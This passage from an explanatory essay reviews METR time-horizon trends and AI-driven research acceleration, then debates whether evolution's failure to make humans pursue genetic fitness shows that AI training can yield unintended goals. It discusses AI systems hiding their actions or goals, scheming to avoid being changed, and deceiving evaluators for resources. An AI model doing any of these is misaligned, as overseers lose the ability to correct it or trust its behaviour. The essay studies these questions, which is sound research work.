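METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how quickly AI is gaining ability. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how they are calculated. Researchers record how long human experts take on various tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success changes with task length. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%.

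Suppose a model completes 90% of the tasks that take a person one hour, 50% of those that take eight hours and 10% of those that take 64 hours. Its time horizon is eight hours, but that doesn't mean it can work reliably for a whole day. If its success rate falls smoothly between those points, its horizon at 80% reliability is only a little over two hours.

The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. *METR time horizons* puts the growth before 2024 at about threefold a year. Early in 2026 it predicted that the faster pace would probably slow that year or the next, but the pace had not slowed by November.

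Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures of AI capability clearly accelerated around when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived in 2024. Developers train these models largely by rewarding correct answers, so the gains may be concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

The trend therefore steepened, but less than the human precedent might suggest. Growth rose from threefold to tenfold a year, or from about 1.6 doublings a year to 3.3. Progress thus became roughly twice as fast, whereas Pope estimated that the arrival of culture brought a 100,000-fold speed-up.

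Another doubling of speed may be under way through the first of Pope's routes, in which AI contributes to AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far this had gone at one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

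A twofold speed-up matters more if each gain speeds up the next. Suppose one generation of models takes a year to develop, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Any number of generations would then fit into two years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

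That condition is uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research entirely, but only moderately more confident that runaway progress would follow. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could slow them down even with unlimited AI labour. The doubling so far rules out only the view that a shortage would slow progress almost immediately.

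### What a smooth trend can hide

Smooth trends in the abilities that developers measure are evidence against ordinary improvements causing a sudden jump in those abilities. Developers can sometimes forecast how the next model will perform. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

But a steady change in a system can have an abrupt effect on the world. Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. An hour before it started, the pile could already almost sustain a chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 0.99 new ones, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about 370 after a hundred rounds. At 1.01, they grow to about 2,700 and keep growing. Yudkowsky expects a similar threshold in deception. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would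 have reason to behave well, whereas one that could hide everything might misbehave.

If traits that nobody selects for can change quickly, as Christiano argues, the measurements could show an AI's coding skill improving steadily while an ability that its developers neither train nor test appears suddenly. A new training method of the kind Byrnes expects could also break the trend, since a trend in models built by existing methods is weak evidence about models built differently. Time horizons also do not measure whether a model's good behaviour will survive in new conditions, which is the subject of the other half of Soares's prediction. Soares said that passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might change his mind, but he did not specify the thresholds in advance.

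Smooth progress can also be very fast. If a horizon of 27 hours grows tenfold each year, it reaches 270 hours after one year (nearly seven working weeks) and 2,700 hours after two (more than a year of full-time work).

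## Human goals as proof that optimization can miss its target

Soares predicts that an AI's good behaviour will fail as its abilities grow, and his argument relies on what happened to human goals. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection favoured genes that spread. It eventually produced humans, who can work out how to have a great many descendants but rarely try to. The World Health Organization estimates that 874 million women used modern contraception in 2021. People also satisfy their evolved taste for sweetness with sucralose, which is about 600 times as sweet as sugar and supplies almost no energy.

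### Executing adaptations

Evolutionary psychologists noticed this mismatch before anyone applied it to AI. Biologists had often modelled animals as if they tried to maximize their fitness. This simplification is useful for predicting, for example, how long a bird will feed in one place, but in the 1980s and 1990s Donald Symons, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and others objected to taking it literally. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, they argued that organisms do not and could not have a general mechanism for maximizing fitness. Tooby and Cosmides instead described organisms as executing adaptations, traits that spread because they helped ancestors reproduce.

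One reason is that no animal can observe its own fitness. The effect of a meal or a mate on the number of one's grandchildren appears decades later, if at all. Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness until the biologist W. D. Hamilton defined it in 1964. Hunger, lust and affection for children instead respond to things an animal can detect at the time.

In 2007, Yudkowsky brought the idea to readers interested in AI. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, he describes a woman who is attracted to a man's confident smile, which in the distant past indicated a man who could provide for children. Her plan to use birth control makes no difference to the attraction. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he imagines creatures that care only about inclusive fitness and would therefore have sex only to reproduce, and asks why natural selection didn't produce them instead of us.

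Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the argument its technical vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what a system is for from what it pursues; a bottle cap, for example, is for keeping water in but pursues nothing. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained system that itself searches for plans or outputs that score well on some objective, which may differ from the training objective. They imagine a program that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same score there, so nobody could tell which the program had learned until it entered a maze with blue doors.

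In their account, evolution is the outer optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers. A decision not to have children is a possible sign that the two objectives differ. They call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

Yudkowsky relies on this example much more heavily in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In item 16, he states that training hard on an exact objective does not create a mind that keeps pursuing that objective in new conditions. His evidence is that humans, the only known case, don't explicitly pursue inclusive fitness. He adds that the mismatch appeared late. On his timeline, people's behavior still promoted their fitness well when they began to farm, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and contraception arrived near the end in a fast burst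 of new technology.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the argument in a chapter called *You Don't Get What You Train For*. Its online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains how the mismatch arises. Squirrels with an urge to hide nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so the urge spread. A squirrel that hid nuts because it wanted descendants might do better, since a few studies suggest that real squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of what they hide. But such a squirrel would have to understand winter, food and mating, and its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them had brains capable of that.

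Human tastes have a similar history. Linking pleasure to sweetness takes a much smaller genetic change than linking it to the concept of nutrition, and the difference between sweetness and nutrition hardly mattered before people could buy sweets.

### The claim that humans refute

Humans are a counterexample to the claim that selecting hard for a criterion *always* produces a mind that pursues that criterion. The counterexample holds only if evolution selected hard for spreading genes, it produced minds with goals, and those goals are something other than spreading genes.

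The human example does not rule out weaker claims, such as that minds pursue the criterion they are optimized for when they can understand it from the start. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness while selection was shaping their desires, so their case does not test that claim.

Humans are only one species among millions, but one counterexample is enough to show that optimization can miss its target. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* summarizes an objection that most of what evolution produced is bacteria and trees, but these have no goals that could match or miss a target.

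The book goes well beyond refuting a universal claim, stating that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained." Robin Hanson quotes this in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review from the week the book appeared, and objects that the same reasoning would condemn any descendants who changed through selection or training, including human ones. A reader answered that good things survive when people who value them deliberately pass them on. Random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin the engine, but changes by a knowledgeable engineer might not. This answers the objection about human descendants, but the reader also concedes that a deliberate process can hit its target.

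Hanson also suspects that past selection can help predict later desires, and the book's example partly supports him. An observer who knew that selection had favoured eating energy-rich food could have predicted that people would like sugar, though probably not that they would manufacture sucralose.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

In 2023 Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, argued that fitness is a measure of selection rather than its target. If he is right, people who ignore fitness are not an example of optimization missing its target.

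Sotala's main example is a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. Suppose one gene has a light variant and a dark variant, and each moth carries two copies. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies, which makes 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder keeps all 36 of the first group, 36 of the second and 8 of the third, and each of these moths passes on 100 copies of the gene. The next generation therefore receives

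light: 36 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 5,400

dark: 36 × 50 + 8 × 100 = 2,600.

The light variant's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45, and the dark variant's is 2,600/80 = 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favoured light moths. It would be strange to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness, because whichever variant the breeder preferred would have had the higher fitness. Sotala argues that the same reasoning applies when the selection is done by hungry birds instead of a breeder.

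In nature, the favoured traits also keep changing. Dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened the towns, because birds found them harder to see. Pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk takes light from its neighbours and outcompetes them, but once all the plants have trunks, they shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

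Biologists and philosophers of biology have defended both sides. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) argues that fitness, under each of four definitions, can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, holds that Darwin's theory explains what adaptations are for, and uses inclusive fitness to identify that purpose.

Sotala argues that selection gave people many separate desires, including for sex, art and their children's survival, and that modern people still have them, so human goals have held up well under new conditions. However, if the target is whatever traits selection favoured, a mismatch is almost impossible to find. Selection favoured a liking for sweetness, for example, and people still like sweetness, so eating sucralose counts as a success even though it provides no calories.

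A defender of the evolution comparison accepted most of Sotala's facts but argued that the comparison requires only desires abstract enough for people to reason about how to satisfy them, not a single, fixed target. Such desires can produce entirely new behaviour. For example, altruism and the fear of death are ancient, but they could not lead anyone to eradicate smallpox until people understood how diseases spread. Sotala replied that people in the distant past would still have understood the motive, and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes.

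Both accept that behaviour in new conditions can differ from what selection favoured by an unknown amount, which is all the existence proof requires. Sotala rejects only the stronger claim that evolution shows AI will go catastrophically wrong by default.

### Eight billion people and 25 billion chickens

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell calculates that humans, measured by population size, are more than ten thousand times as successful as a typical species of great ape. He argues that a real failure would have been a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. People could not be descended from such a species (an observation selection effect), but they could have found the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants, and no such ruins are known.

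Population size is a poor guide to what minds pursue, though. At any time there are more than 25 billion chickens, about three for every person, because people like to eat them. By this measure, chickens have done even better than humans, but their own goals had very little to do with it. In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell's opponent, TekhneMakre, makes the related point that people develop technology for their own reasons, and that this makes them powerful and, for now, also produces more copies of human DNA.

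Population growth may not last. The United Nations' 2024 projections put world fertility at about 2.3 children per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below the roughly 2.1 a population needs to replace itself. The UN expected the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline slowly. South Korea had about 0.75 children per woman in 2024, a rate that would make each generation little more than a third the size of the one before.

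Cannell regards forecasts of human extinction as speculation, and thinks natural selection would correct a serious shortage of births. People who want children have more of them, so any genes that contribute to the wish should spread. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies* finds little empirical support for the idea that selection has stopped mattering in recent populations. But selection is slow. If 1% of people carry a gene that gives them 5% more surviving children, the odds of carrying it grow by a factor of 1.05 per generation, so the gene would take about 94 generations, or more than 2,000 years, to reach half the population. The contraceptive pill has been on the market only since about 1960. *Applying Evolutionary Anthropology* calls such a delay adaptive lag, in which the environment changes faster than organisms adapt to it.

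Even if selection will eventually remove a mismatch, the mismatch still shows that optimization can miss its target. Someone worried about AI would take little comfort in knowing that a later version might have better goals.

### A share of the next generation

TekhneMakre objects that natural selection favours genes that increase their *relative* frequency, meaning their share of the species' gene pool, rather than large populations. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* likewise notes that biologists generally think in relative terms, so the growth of the species as a whole drops out of the calculation.

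The two measures can conflict. Suppose carriers of a gene always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the more carriers there are, the fewer offspring everyone leaves. A population without the gene stays the same size, while one made up entirely of carriers shrinks by 10% per generation. The gene still spreads until everyone has it, and twenty generations later the population is about an eighth of the size it was at that point. Cannell replies that populations and species also compete, which works against such genes. TekhneMakre accepts this but thinks nearly all the selection that shaped humans was within the species.

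If success is measured by the relative frequency of genes, humanity as a whole can't do well or badly, because one gene can only become more common if others become less common. Only particular genes, and the people who carry them, can do well or badly, and whether they do depends on the comparison group. For example, a South Korean woman with one child contributes more than the average to the next generation of Koreans, but less than the average to the next generation of humans.

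Most people also fall far short of what they could achieve by this measure. In 2023 a Dutch court banned a man from donating more sperm after he had fathered at least 550 children. He had passed on at least 275 times as many copies of his genes as a father of two, without having to raise the children. Many healthy men could father far more children by becoming donors, yet few show any interest.

Cannell answers that in many species most individuals never reproduce, so individual failure is normal. He also notes that some people do seem to pursue fitness, such as men who donate sperm for little or no pay. TekhneMakre agrees about the most prolific donors but thinks there are very few of them. On this view, the test is whether people would have had more children if they had tried to, and a great many obviously would have. By contrast, a salmon that dies on the way upstream could not have done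 better by wanting offspring more.

Having a small family made sense for Swedish parents who wanted successful children, but it didn't maximize their fitness. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) used records of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 to test whether parents who have fewer children and invest more in each end up with more descendants in the long run. The descendants of people with small families did better at school and earned more, but they did not go on to have more children.

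Sotala argues that limiting births is not new, since some hunter-gatherers practise infanticide and foragers generally have smaller families than farmers. A critic objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because the mother has already borne the dangers and burdens of pregnancy. That seems right, and it explains why contraception made such a difference. But Sotala's evidence also supports the existence proof, because if people have always weighed children against other things they wanted, their minds were never aimed at fitness alone, even in the conditions that shaped them.

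### What people say they want

Most people want children, but very few want to spread their genes as widely as possible. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children, and takes the other 78% as evidence that the desire for children remains strong.

Soares had already addressed this point in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He agrees that people care very much about their children, and thinks this is consistent with his claim that they regularly give up fitness for other things. He asks whether readers would let someone replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that was better at finding safe places with plenty of food, or agree to die if a machine made from their atoms would then spread their genes as efficiently as possible. A true fitness maximizer would accept both offers. Soares also asks whether parents would think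 almost everything of value had been lost if their children moved into silicon bodies and no longer had genomes.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post from January 2026, challenges that last example. It argues that "gene" can mean either a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, and that selection acts on the unit of heredity. If selection favoured the quantity of DNA, animals would carry spare copies in their cells, but human red blood cells don't have a nucleus. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people may care about passing on some of their traits but not about genes specifically. The post replies that passing on traits is spreading genes in the relevant sense, so silicon children who inherited their parents' traits and passed them on would count as a success. The objection doesn't affect the example of sperm donation, because a man who never donates forgoes hundreds of children who would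 have inherited his traits.

The author concludes that humans are somewhat aligned with propagating their genes. Most people want a future with many people like themselves, and a stronger urge to reproduce might have left them less time for the inventions that let the population grow. One reader doubted that anyone could define or measure that last effect. The reader thought that people produce babies at a rate far better than chance but far below the optimum, and that either "aligned" or "misaligned" could describe this.

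Despite its title, the post accepts that evolution seems to show that such a mismatch can occur. But it criticizes people for trying to conclude much more from the example, partly by ignoring how differently engineers train AI.

TekhneMakre started from the other side but came to a similar view after the exchange with Cannell, deciding that it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, which has no goals for them to share. Even so, evolution selected very hard for one thing and produced minds that try to do another. Soares also agrees that evolution can't want anything, but he doesn't find this reassuring. He suspects that an AI might likewise regard human wishes as too incoherent to count as clear goals, and that it wouldn't much care about them even if they were clear.

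Soares argues, more controversially, that the future would not be very good for humans if an AI valued human welfare only partially, the way people value their genetic fitness. People do want children, but with enough technology they found ways to satisfy many of their other desires without having them.

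## Whether the case of evolution carries over to training AI models

Natural selection produced minds that do not aim at what it selected for, and teachers still use this as a standard example. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses it to explain why a trained model may end up with an objective of its own. But natural selection and gradient descent are different processes, so the human case is evidence about AI only if the cause of the mismatch in humans can also occur in training a network.

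### A genome and a network

The table compares natural selection and gradient descent with learning within a lifetime, which some critics consider a better match for AI training.

| | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which guide the growth of a brain | Connections in the brain | Parameters of the network |
| Feedback | Surviving descendants | Pleasure, pain and surprise, moment by moment | An error for each batch of examples |
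| Who chooses the target | Nobody | Nobody; inherited drives supply most of it | Developers |
| Who checks the result | Nobody | Parents, teachers and others, from outside | Developers, who can also look inside |

Natural selection shapes minds indirectly. Genes affect how the brain grows and which experiences it finds rewarding, but no gene contains the belief that honey is good. The brain has to learn that. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the network that does the thinking.

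A large AI model can also store far more information than the human genome. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, say that it probably contains far less, since much of the sequence is partly random. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the genome's maximum.

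In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that natural selection could add only a handful of bits per generation to our ancestors' genes. Hledík and colleagues prove a limit on this rate that rises with population size and variation in fitness, so no single figure is right for every species. But even at 1,000 bits per generation, selection would have added less than 40 megabytes over the roughly 300,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees.

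Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference makes AI less likely to turn out kind. They argue that genes had little room for detailed instructions on how to seem friendly, and that the simplest way to build an animal that looked like a good friend was to build one that was. A large network has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it can seem friendly without being friendly. Their argument is partly a guess, since biologists have no settled theory of how friendship evolved. It also creates a difficulty for the book, because if evolution and training are so different that human kindness doesn't carry over to AI, the human mismatch may not carry over either, unless it came from something the two processes share.

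### Mutations and gradients

Natural selection works on random variations, while gradient descent calculates which way to move each parameter, but this difference matters less than it seems. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) considered a network that changes by small random mutations, which are kept or rejected according to their effect on its error. They proved that as the mutations become very small, this process becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise, and that the noise averages out over many runs.

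Buckman similarly claims in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in any trait of living things follows the gradient of fitness, and that calculating this gradient directly is a much more efficient way to get the same update.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used an evolutionary method instead of reinforcement learning, the usual method of training by reward, on language models that had already learned from text. In each round they made 30 copies of a model, changed all the parameters of each copy slightly at random, scored the copies, and moved the original towards the changes that had scored well. One task was to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 10% to 60.5% on this task, compared with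 32.5% for the best result from reinforcement learning.

Models trained with the evolutionary method were also less likely to exploit flaws in the reward. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the method rewarding a group of similar models together, which makes the reward harder to exploit than when it goes to a single model. So random mutation alone doesn't make a process more likely to miss its target. However, these experiments mutated the network directly, whereas biological evolution mutates a genome, which builds a brain that then learns for itself.

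### Engineers in evolution's place

Byrnes made the fullest case against the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI means artificial general intelligence. He disputed a forecast with three parts. First, engineers will run an automated search that finds an intelligent program. Second, the search will do most of the design work, so the engineers won't understand what it found. Third, the program will be intelligent without the search still running, just as a person can answer a hard question without waiting for several generations of descendants. Byrnes expected at least one of these to be false of the first AGI.

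He preferred to compare the genome to the computer code that engineers write. Learning within a lifetime then corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. Evolution has no counterpart in training, because engineers fill its role by writing the code.

Past engineering supports Byrnes. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they designed their aircraft themselves instead of imitating evolution to find a design. People also wrote the well-known learning algorithms themselves. Byrnes thinks this is because automated search is good at finding programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer. A search that copied evolution would have to let each candidate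 learn about the world from scratch before judging it. If that took a year, ten years of searching would give only ten rounds of feedback, so engineers would do better to examine each failure and fix it.

Byrnes said the weakest point in his own case was that training might produce a model that already knows a great deal and can work out new things without further training. He thought this unlikely, but accepted that the comparison with evolution might hold if it happened. Language models have since moved in that direction. They get their knowledge from gradient descent and can then reason at length about a new problem while their parameters stay the same. Buckman accordingly treats gradient descent as the counterpart of evolution, and what a model picks up from the examples and instructions in its prompt as the counterpart of learning.

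Neither way of matching the parts of the analogy settles whether AI will have the intended goals. Byrnes said he had no idea which kind of development would be safer, and he expected very difficult problems with goals in both.

### Learning within a lifetime

In 2022 Pope asked the narrower question of which past cases best predict how an AI's values will relate to its training. He gave five reasons for changing the reference class (the set of cases treated as similar enough to predict a new one) from the evolution of human values to the way each person acquires values.

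He argued that lifetime learning resembles training more closely than evolution does, because both act directly on the system that thinks and adjust an enormous number of connections. There is also more evidence about lifetime learning, since humans evolved once but billions of people have grown up. Their brains and upbringings differed, so they cover a wider range of learning processes than a single evolutionary history does. Researchers can also observe and experiment on people who are learning today, whereas nobody knows exactly what selection favoured in the distant past.

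Pope's last and most important reason is that no ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none could value it more than others did. Selection can only favour differences that exist, so it could never favour people who cared about fitness as such. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly noted that early humans could not learn about DNA from their senses. For a brain to care about DNA, the genome would have had to specify an inborn model of it, which is much harder than specifying pain or food.

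On this account, the human mismatch doesn't show that it is hard to make a mind value something it understands. Language models can read descriptions of the goals their developers intend, so training can work on networks that already represent those goals.

A mind can understand a goal without having it, though. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith imagines freezing technology at its present level and letting selection act for a very long time on humans who know what fitness is. Some might come to value fitness for its own sake, and others might value something close to it, such as having as many children as possible. Others might care about something else and pursue fitness only to gain power for their own values later. Carlsmith also suggests a version closer to machine learning, in which selection acts directly on whole brains that already have all these concepts. A mind that has the concept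 of the target can adopt the target or pretend to, and early humans could do neither with genetic fitness because they had no concept of it.

Pope roughly weighted the evidence as 60% human learning, 4% evolution and 36% everything else, including economics, game theory and results from machine learning. He called the estimate "not very deeply considered" and later noted that he had shifted a lot of weight towards machine-learning results.

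One reader took the 4% as a claim about where human values come from, and asked whether a snake with human-level intelligence would acquire 96% of human values by growing up among people. Pope answered that the percentages were weights on evidence, not on causes, and that the snake would probably learn very different values because it would find different things rewarding. The example still shows that what a learner comes to value depends heavily on what evolution built into it, and in AI training developers have to supply that part.

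Another reader drew a less comforting lesson from Pope's fifth reason, suggesting that natural selection may have produced desires for food and sex because fitness itself was too hard a target. Selection also had billions of attempts, each with little chance of causing a global catastrophe.

Lifetime learning doesn't perfectly match people's values to the reward signal in their brains either. Pope points out that most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed someone they loved. They value the person rather than the reward signal that helped them learn to value that person. Lifetime learning, his preferred comparison, is therefore another case where a mind doesn't aim at what trained it, although he thinks a person's values are much easier to predict from their rewarding experiences than from natural selection.

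### One premise among several

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that evolution was a fine way to show that training doesn't automatically produce the intended behaviour in new conditions, but a bad way to show how hard the problem is. His main objection was that nothing in evolution was trying to make creatures that would maximize their fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent.

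MacAskill listed several advantages developers have over evolution. They can watch a model in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail, and can partly see what is going on inside it. They can shape a single mind in detail throughout training, while selection acts on random variations. They can also train against a general desire to gain power or make copies of oneself, which evolution strongly favored.

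Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had left out most of the book's argument. In Gillen's reading, evolution supports only one premise, that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The case for extreme danger needs further premises:

- Some of the complications are hard to detect.
- Some are hard to fix.
- Some appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, changed its own mind or built other AIs.

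MacAskill's advantages help with detecting and fixing problems but don't affect whether the problems arise. Gillen thought the odd behaviour of existing language models showed how poorly current methods detect and fix problems, and that MacAskill had ignored the complications that appear late.

A critic in the discussion that followed doubted that many readers would understand the book this way. He also complained that he could not remember any careful treatment in it of what happens when developers examine a half-trained model and adjust the training. Gillen agreed that there was none, but thought this mattered little if problems are hard to see in a model's behaviour and fixes often fail in new situations.

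Gillen seems right about the argument's structure. But on his reading, evolution gives little support to the book's conclusion, because the premises about detection and repair need their own evidence. He and MacAskill agree about what evolution shows but disagree about how well developers can find and correct mistakes. Natural selection isn't evidence about that, because it involved no one looking for mistakes.

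### Tame foxes and orange tigers

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, proposes selective breeding as a better comparison than evolution, since a breeder chooses a target and checks the result. Christiano thinks humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction, would quite likely show both traits across the range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he expects it might break down only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities."

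Breeders have a simple formula for what to expect:

R = h²S,

where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and R is the improvement in the next generation. If animals average 50 on a scale of docility, the chosen parents average 60 and h² is 0.3, their offspring will average 53. Ten generations at that rate would bring the average to 80, provided that enough variation remains.

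In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. After ten generations about 18% of the pups eagerly sought human contact, and after twenty about 35% did. Some foxes also developed floppy ears and white patches, though nobody had selected for these traits. Researchers dispute how much of these changes the experiment caused, because the founding animals came from fur farms that had already bred them for other purposes.

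Christiano's argument also depends on how training proceeds. He sees no reason for developers to train a system only while it is weak and then rely on it to behave well after a huge jump in intelligence. He thinks they can keep training it as its abilities grow, with help from systems almost as capable as it is. He has also argued that docility is an easier target than a particular complex goal.

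A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied with the example of tigers, giving his own view but expecting it to mostly represent the institute's. Tigers' orange fur is conspicuous to people, but deer and similar prey have trouble telling orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for their prey to see but did not otherwise constrain their colour, which became one that a deer could never have predicted. Developers likewise select only for the qualities they know how to measure. He added that a breeder starts with a familiar animal, such as a dog, and still gets dogs, while an AI system can vary in many more ways. Even with dogs, breeders who wanted flat-faced pugs also got pugs that struggle to breathe.

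The tiger example supports the claim that a system produced by selection can have surprising traits. It doesn't show that those traits will be dangerous. Nor does it show that developers will remain unable to see them, because researchers, unlike deer, can invent new tests.

*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, describes two more harmful failures of artificial selection. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate more larvae instead of having fewer offspring. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got bullies that made their neighbours less productive. The optimist replies that a breeder who thought carefully about the selection pressure could have predicted this. Breeders can also correct such mistakes. When the geneticist William Muir selected hens by the output of their whole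 cage, annual deaths fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations.

The optimist also thinks gradient descent gives developers much more control than breeders have. Nobody could breed an animal to speak perfect English, because breeding mostly rearranges existing traits and gives breeders little feedback from each generation. Developers can give a network billions of examples of what they want.

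A related criticism of the tiger argument is that training doesn't choose at random among the many possible networks that would pass the same tests. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and separate training runs often produce similar results. This is good evidence against the idea that anything could come out of training. However, the simplest pattern in the data may not be the one the developers had in mind. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that image classifiers often rely on patterns that do help to identify objects but mean nothing to people. The classifiers' developers, like the deer, couldn't see these patterns.

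Breeding may also leave out the most dangerous stage. One defender of the evolution comparison argued that humans gained the power to remake a world they could once barely change, which gave them many new ways to satisfy old desires. A capable AI could go through a similar change, which developers can't easily reproduce in a test. For example, offering someone the chance to rule the galaxy would reveal little, because the person wouldn't believe the offer.

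Two mathematical models suggest that the outcome of breeding AI depends on how well people can judge what they are rewarding. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI systems that design their successors while humans decide which systems get resources. If deceiving the human evaluators brings a system more resources than its ability alone would earn, selection favours both ability and deception.

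*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that alignment can survive selection even if serving people lowers a system's fitness, as long as people direct their rewards accurately enough to the aligned systems. Suppose that serving people lowers a system's fitness by 2 units and a reward raises it by 10. If people reward 90% of aligned systems and 30% of the others, alignment brings an average of 6 extra units in rewards, more than the 2 it loses. If the others fool people often enough to be rewarded 80% of the time, alignment brings only 1 extra unit, and selection works against it. These results are about simplified populations, not real AI systems, but they show that Christiano's careful breeders would need to distinguish aligned systems from the others accurately enough.

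### What the differences change

A difference between evolution and AI training weakens the claim that gradient descent *could* produce unintended goals only if it removes a cause of the mismatch between human goals and genetic fitness. Two differences do. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, whereas a language model can represent its developers' goals. The genome also had little room to specify a complicated goal, while a large network has plenty. If the missing concept and the limited room had been the only causes of the mismatch, the human case would give no reason to think that gradient descent could produce unintended goals.

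But another cause is common to both processes. Natural selection could hardly distinguish a liking for sweetness from a desire for nutrition while both led to the same food, and gradient descent has the same limitation. If two networks with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ give the same answers to every training example, their training losses L(θ₁) and L(θ₂) are equal, however differently the networks would behave on other inputs. More detailed feedback doesn't remove the problem, because the gradient shows how each parameter affects the loss, not whether the network achieves a low loss for the right reason. The possibility claim therefore still holds, but on the narrower ground that training can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour in training.

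The developers' other advantages weaken only the claim that unintended goals are *likely*. Developers can add training examples in which the intended goal and possible unintended ones lead to different behaviour. They can also test a model in unusual situations, examine its internal workings, and keep correcting it as it becomes more capable. Each of these makes a lasting mistake less likely, but none rules one out, because developers have to think of the unintended goal or notice its effects.

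Some differences between evolution and training make unintended goals more likely to last in AI models. For example, a model that understands its training could hide its goals by behaving well to avoid being changed, which no animal has done under natural selection. Only experiments on trained models can show how often gradient descent produces unintended goals and how often developers catch them.

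## Unintended goals demonstrated in AI models themselves

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had only a hypothetical example of a program with an unintended goal, one that learned to seek red things instead of doors, and they used evolution as their real example. Researchers have since trained models that learned unintended goals. These models have largely replaced humans as evidence that gradient descent can produce such goals, because citing them requires no argument about genomes and brains.

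### Running past the coin

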